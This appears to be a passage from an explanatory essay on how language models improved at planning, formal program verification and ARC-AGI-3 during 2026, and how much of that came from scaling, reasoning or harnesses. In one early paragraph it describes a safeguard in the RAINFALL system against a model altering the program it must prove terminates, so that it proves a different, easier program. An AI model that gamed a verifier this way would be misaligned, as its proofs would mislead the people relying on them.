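For a loop that subtracts 1 from $x$ while $x$ is positive, $x$ itself works. A harder example repeats two steps while $x$ is positive: it subtracts $y$ from $x$ and then adds 1 to $y$. Starting from $x = 1$ and $y = -2$, the values of $x$ are 1, 3, 4, 4, 3, 1 and −2. Because $x$ first rises, it can't serve as the ranking function, and no other linear formula works either. The proof needs two phases. In the first, $-y$ falls until $y$ is positive. From then on, $x$ falls until the loop ends. (This assumes that the numbers never become too large for the computer to store.)

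The researchers' system, RAINFALL, prompts a language model to add such a function to the program, along with the conditions it has to meet. One check makes sure that the model has not changed the original code, because it might, for example, replace "subtract $y$" with "subtract 1" and then correctly prove that the wrong program stops. Other checks make sure that no condition is missing and that all of them hold. If a check fails, RAINFALL gives the model the reason and has it try again, up to six attempts in total. LLM-Modulo uses the same arrangement, but for plans instead of proofs.

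RAINFALL, using DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, proved that 333 of 358 programs terminate. PROTON 2.1, the 2026 winner in the competition's termination category, proved 311, and the two together proved 346. On a subset of 170 programs, GPT-5.5 solved 163, DeepSeek solved 161 and Claude Opus 4.7 solved 160. DeepSeek found 302 of its 333 proofs on the first attempt, so most of them did not depend on the feedback.

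These results can't be compared directly with the 41% for witnesses, because all 358 programs have a single loop and terminate, so the system never had to recognise a program that runs forever. But they show that newer models can often produce the proof as well as the verdict, at least for small programs. Models have also improved at proving what programs compute. *Agentic Proving for Program Verification* (2026) reports that Claude Code proved implementations correct for 87.5% of the problems in CLEVER, a benchmark that uses the proof checker Lean.

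### Machine-checked proofs for 123 libraries

The largest project of this kind so far deals with software that people use. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude, in collaboration with the company Theorem, proved security properties for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The work started from fuzz tests, small programs that feed a library huge numbers of varied inputs to see whether it crashes. Claude's proofs cover every input up to a size limit, including those never tested.

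EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) lists the exact properties and bounds:

- The proofs cover 239 entry points, the places where a fuzz test calls a library, and not everything the libraries can do.
- For any input under 64 MB, the test program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a condition that the programmer wrote into the code).
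- The program runs as a single thread with a fixed amount of memory, on a mathematical model of Linux and a RISC-V processor.

The number of possible inputs under 64 MB has more than 150 million digits, so testing them all is impossible. According to OpenNET (2026), a Russian technology site, the proofs total about 180 million lines, or about 600,000 for each compiled program. That is too much for anyone to read, but the proof checker Rocq verifies every step.

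If Claude proved that each program "exits normally", each proof also shows that the program halts on every input in a vast but finite set. A proof that a program never crashes would not show this, since a program can loop forever without crashing.

By Rice's theorem, no program can decide for every program whether it is free of such errors. The project did not need to, because Claude could fail on some programs, and Anthropic is publishing the specifications of those Claude could not prove. Claude could also change the code, whereas the program in the halting problem is fixed. A developer can rewrite a program until it is both correct and easier to prove. OpenNET reports that Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzz tests had missed and prepared fixes for them.

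The guarantee covers only the property that was proved, and it holds only if the model of the computer is accurate. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing what to prove and under which assumptions. A library could pass all these checks and still return wrong results, just as a plan can be valid for a task that nobody intended.

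Most desktop computers and servers use x86 processors, which are harder to model than RISC-V. A week after Anthropic's announcement, the security company Zellic published a machine-checked proof covering a complete x86 program running on Linux. Leip (2026) writes in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* that the project combines frontier models with guidance from human experts.

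## What size contributed and what other changes did

Language models have improved at planning very quickly. In the study by Corrêa and colleagues, GPT-3.5 solved no tasks and GPT-5 solved 205 of 360. But new models usually differ from older ones in more than size, so comparisons that change only one thing are better evidence of what scaling alone does.

### Switching on reasoning in the same model

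*BANGLAPLAN* (Masud, Alam and Islam, 2026) made one such comparison with 1,000 everyday planning problems in Bangla. In one problem, a student has to print her exam card, which takes 10 minutes at a shop that opens at 8:00, and then travel for 25 minutes to the exam centre. If the centre closes its gate at 8:45, she can get there in time. If it closes at 8:30, the correct answer is that no plan exists. About a quarter of the problems are impossible in this way.

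The researchers tested four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 without written reasoning, and the largest also with it:

| Parameters | Correct plans for possible requests | Impossible requests recognised | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 4.2% | 0.8% | 3.3% |
| 4 billion | 8.3% | 30.9% | 14.1% |
| 9 billion | 12.8% | 39.5% | 19.6% |
| 27 billion | 19.5% | 64.1% | 30.9% |
| 27 billion, with reasoning | 76.9% | 90.2% | 80.3% |

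Reasoning raised the overall score by 49.4 percentage points. But the overall score is a poor measure of planning, since a program that always answered "impossible" would score 25.6%. Without reasoning, the largest model answered "impossible" on almost half the problems.

The share of correct plans is a more useful measure. It rose by about 4.1 percentage points with each doubling of model size, while reasoning raised it by 57.4 points. At 4.1 points per doubling, matching the effect of reasoning would take 14 more doublings, or a model with more than 400 trillion parameters.

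This exaggerates the difference, because percentage points are hard to gain near zero. The odds of a correct plan (the number of right answers for each wrong one) are a fairer measure. Each doubling of size multiplied the odds by about 1.6, while reasoning multiplied them by

$$\frac{0.769/0.231}{0.195/0.805} \approx 14.$$

By this measure, reasoning helped about as much as doubling the model's size six times, to about 1.5 trillion parameters. Both estimates assume that the trend continues far beyond the sizes tested. Even without them, reasoning clearly helped more than going from 2 to 27 billion parameters.

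Size could still matter a lot. Masud and colleagues switched on reasoning only in the largest model, and the smallest might have gained much less from it. Alibaba had also trained the model to reason, so the comparison measures what written reasoning adds after that training. It doesn't separate the effect of the training from the effect of size.

The researchers also trained the 2-billion-parameter model further on 834 of the problems, giving it the correct answers but no reasoning. Its overall score on the remaining problems rose from 2.4% to 27.1%, mostly because it learned to answer "impossible" 91% of the time. Its share of correct plans rose only from 3.2% to 4.0%. The result is only suggestive because it comes from one small model trained in one way.

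### Two abilities that respond differently

An overall score can also rise while one part of planning hardly improves. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for such a part using ACPBench Hard, the test that divides planning into eight kinds of question. They tested 11 open models with up to 27 billion parameters. The models answered directly, with written reasoning, or (in most cases) with a scratchpad, a set of files for recording the states they had explored.

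The researchers analysed the answers with item response theory, a method from educational testing. It estimates how able each test-taker is and how difficult each question is from the pattern of right and wrong answers. In the version that fitted best, each model has two abilities, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, and each question has two difficulties, $b_1$ and $b_2$. The probability of a correct answer is

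$$p = \sigma(\theta_1 - b_1)\,\sigma(\theta_2 - b_2), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

Because the probabilities of getting each part right are multiplied, a high probability on one part can't make up for a low one on the other. If a model has a 90% chance of getting the first part of a question right and a 10% chance on the second, it answers correctly 9% of the time. Raising the first chance to 100% would increase this only to 10%.

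Huang and colleagues distinguish two abilities. Operational reasoning is working out which actions are possible now and what they change. Structural enumeration is working out what can ever become true and what every plan has to pass through. The table shows how each changed with size and method, in the same units as $\theta$. The last two rows are relative to answering directly.

| Change | Operational reasoning | Structural enumeration |
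|---|---|---|
| Larger model, per unit of log size | +4.34 | +0.07 |
| Written reasoning | +1.81 | −0.39 |
| Scratchpad | +1.97 | −1.19 |

If this is right, neither larger models nor longer reasoning will fix one of the two parts of planning. Scores can still rise without that ability improving. On questions about which facts can become true and which facts every plan must pass through, the models averaged about 29% with written reasoning, while Qwen3.5-27B scored 57% and 54%, respectively. In the statistical model, such gains come from operational reasoning, which these questions also need.

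The evidence for two abilities rather than one is also fairly modest. The two-ability model correctly predicted 86.1% of held-out answers, compared with 84.7% for a one-ability model.

A further experiment tested whether enumerating the reachable states is the obstacle by giving Qwen3.5-27B complete, correct information about them. Its score on which facts can become true rose from 56.9% to 70.0%. But its score on facts that every plan must pass through stayed about the same (53.8% and 52.3%), and its score on finding actions that can never become possible rose only from 6.9% to 10.0%. Missing information about the states therefore explains only part of the weakness.

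The researchers also had the model write a program to list the states. It usually translated the task wrongly, and its score on questions about which facts can become true fell to 35.4%. But whenever its program listed the states correctly, the model answered correctly on all eight kinds of question. Tools could therefore help with some tasks that larger size did not improve, if the model can describe the task to them accurately. Huang and colleagues did not test frontier models, which may behave differently.

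### When more computation stops helping

Reasoning brought a large gain on the Bangla problems, but Li, Ming and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* that adding even more computation often didn't help. They tested ten models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 496 long tasks in web search, programming, reasoning and tool use. They then added test-time compute to some of the models in two ways.

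In one set of runs, whenever a model tried to finish before using a set number of tokens, a program prompted it to continue. Scores usually rose at first, then levelled off or fell. For Qwen3-235B on search tasks, the last statistically significant gain came at about 112,000 tokens. Some models failed in longer runs on problems they had answered correctly in shorter ones. Having the model summarise its progress, or giving it feedback from GPT-5, generally raised scores but did not prevent the levelling off.

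In the other set, each model made several independent attempts. Going from one attempt to four raised by about half the chance that at least one was correct. But the models often failed to identify a correct attempt. Using GPT-5 as the judge usually worked even worse than letting a model judge its own attempts.

Forcing a model to continue when it would otherwise stop is an artificial way to use computation, so the levelling off may come partly from the method. The test used 189 search tasks and ran each once, so it could also have missed a small real gain. Choosing among attempts is less of a problem for formal planning tasks, where a verifier such as VAL can identify the valid plan.

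Verifiers seem to help with less formal planning too. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reviews results on TravelPlanner, which tests trip planning with many requirements. GPT-4 succeeded 0.6% of the time, later reasoning models reached about 10%, and combining reasoning models with formal verifiers and other critics raised this to about 65%. The review also reports that a higher reasoning setting lowered accuracy in most runs on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, another set of agent tests. Some reasoning is clearly much better than none, but the benefit of adding more depends on the model and on whether anything reliable can check the results.

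### From under 1% to 100% on ARC-AGI-3

The fastest recent improvement came on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small turn-based games without instructions. The player has to find out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. When the ARC Prize foundation launched the test in March 2026, people could solve every game and frontier models scored under 1%. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100%.

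That score depends on the harness, the program that shows the model the game and carries out its moves. In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. A second harness, adapted to OpenAI's models, also preserves their hidden reasoning between moves and condenses older parts of the record.

| Date (2026) | Model | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|---|
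| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The September figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the 100% comes from ARC Prize's published results list. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted the 70.3% from ARC Prize in November.

OpenAI had shown in July how much the harness matters. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 because the official harness discarded its reasoning after every action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that keeping the reasoning and condensing the record tripled the model's score. With these changes, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no frontier model had got past the first level in the official harness. ARC Prize replied that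 it uses the same harness for every company's models to keep the comparison fair. A standard harness does allow fair comparisons, but it can hide much of what a model can do.

For GPT-6 Astra, the harness mattered more than the amount of reasoning. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the model scored 96.7% in the adapted harness with reasoning switched off, well above its best score in the standard one. With reasoning off, there is little hidden reasoning to preserve, so most of the benefit presumably came from a fuller record of earlier moves. More reasoning did help in the standard harness, where the model had less information, raising its score from 38.6% at medium effort to 62.7% at the maximum.

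These gains came without any change to the model's parameters, so size can't explain them. Size could help explain the 55-point difference between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra in the standard harness. But OpenAI hasn't said how the two models differ in size, data or training, so outsiders can't tell how much each factor contributed.

Much smaller systems can also do well. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a competition entry built on an open model with 176 billion parameters, compressed to run on a single graphics card. The system tries out short series of moves and records confirmed rules, rejected ideas and useful programs in files it can consult throughout the game. Its best submission scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize lists 5.81% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 2.55% for Inkling 2 Small, although these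 scores may not come from the same games. Frieder credits the combination of many design and training choices.

The competition for ARC-AGI-2, the earlier set of visual puzzles, gives similar evidence. Entries have to run offline on limited hardware, which makes very large models impractical. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026. Better open models may account for much of this, and some of them may have used more computation in training. But the improvement can't have come mainly from running larger models.

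### Checking a forecast from 2024

In June 2024, it was much less clear whether language models would get this far. *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, questioned whether scaling would let them reason carefully about unfamiliar problems. Failures on Blocksworld, scheduling, and the ARC puzzles suggested that it might not. The post treated the collapse of scores on disguised Blocksworld as the strongest evidence against scaling.

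The post included probabilities, which the author revised that November in *LLMs Look Increasingly Like General Reasoners*. Four of the forecasts can be compared with what has happened since:

| Forecast | June 2024 | November 2024 | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models keep improving at Blocksworld and ARC as they scale | 75% | 100% | They improved, but not only through scaling |
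| Models on their own reach 85% on ARC before systems with added tools do | 10% | 20% | Hard to judge |
| The GPT-6 or Claude 5 generation, with Python and repeated attempts, reaches 85% on ARC | 75% | 90% | Yes: GPT-6.2 scored 98.5% on the original ARC puzzles |
| The current architecture, with tools, becomes able to do original AI research | 65% | 80% | No exact test was set |

The optimistic forecasts did well. For example, disguising the names now barely lowers Gemini 3.1 Pro's score. But the author became more confident mainly because o1-preview succeeded on disguised Blocksworld. In the follow-up, the author treats this as evidence for "LLMs scaling straight to AGI" (artificial general intelligence), although o1-preview differed from earlier models mainly in its training and use of reasoning.

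One commenter thought OpenAI had probably built o1 on the same base model as GPT-4o or GPT-4 Turbo. If so, the score on disguised tasks rose from under 5% to over 50% with little or no increase in model size. The author acknowledged that o1-preview used much more computation per answer, but replied that the important question was whether language models could reason generally at all. That is reasonable, but whether scaling alone is enough is a separate question.

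The second forecast is hard to judge because a model on its own is now hard to distinguish from a model with added tools. GPT-6 Astra's score changed by more than 35 points depending on how the harness handled its memory, and it isn't obvious which result should count as the model's own. As for original research, OpenAI credits GPT-5.6 Sol with solving the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing mathematical problem, but the forecast concerned AI research, and the author conceded that it was too vague to check.

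### The dispute over scaling alone

The 2024 post describes two opposing views. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expected further scaling to produce systems that could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, thought language models only matched patterns from their training data and would never do such work, however large they became.

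*LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* notes that Aschenbrenner expected gains from what he called "unhobbling" as well as from size. Unhobbling includes giving models tools and better ways to use the abilities they already have. Reasoning and better harnesses are changes of this kind, so the results since then fit his view better than they fit scaling alone. Those results also count against Chollet's 2024 position as the post describes it, unless reasoning models are different enough to count as a new approach.

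Another argument for scaling was that it would make models more reliable. AI researchers Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken suggested that models failed at long tasks simply because errors accumulate. If so, larger models that make fewer mistakes could complete longer plans. This is plausible for tasks with a known routine, but less so for the railway puzzles, where the main difficulty was finding a layout that worked.

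The psychologist Gary Marcus has argued for almost a decade that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra builds something like this when it plays ARC-AGI-3. The model invents a compact notation for each game and uses it to plan its moves. For example, the entry "L8: hub q2 (8↓)" records the level and the position of a part. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026), Marcus called this "extraordinarily" vindicating.

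Marcus may be right that symbolic models are useful, but that isn't evidence that they need a different architecture, because a language model can write symbolic notation as ordinary text. OpenAI has published too little about how Astra works to rule out a separate symbolic component, and Marcus also complains about the lack of information.

Marcus also disputes a claim by OpenAI's Greg Brockman that Astra is artificial general intelligence. He expects it to do best where a program can check the answers and to have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks. Astra's results are already uneven. It scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 but averaged 49.8% on the planning puzzles in MindTopo.

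Yann LeCun also wants a different architecture, partly because he argues that errors accumulate. That argument is weaker for models that check their work. In March 2026, Demis Hassabis still held the intermediate view that large models need to be combined with search and planning. His view is compatible with recent progress, since reasoning models already do some of this search in their text. Whether this search counts as a new ingredient depends partly on whether training a model to do it is a new method or an extension of the old one.

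How well these results apply to other kinds of planning depends on how easily a model can describe the situation. A game in ARC-AGI-3 fits into a line or two of Astra's notation, and a Blocksworld state is a list of which block is on which. A model can write such a state down, change it and check it. A busy kitchen or a business negotiation has far more details that might matter, and many of them are hard to describe briefly. Success on the games is therefore weaker evidence about planning in those settings.
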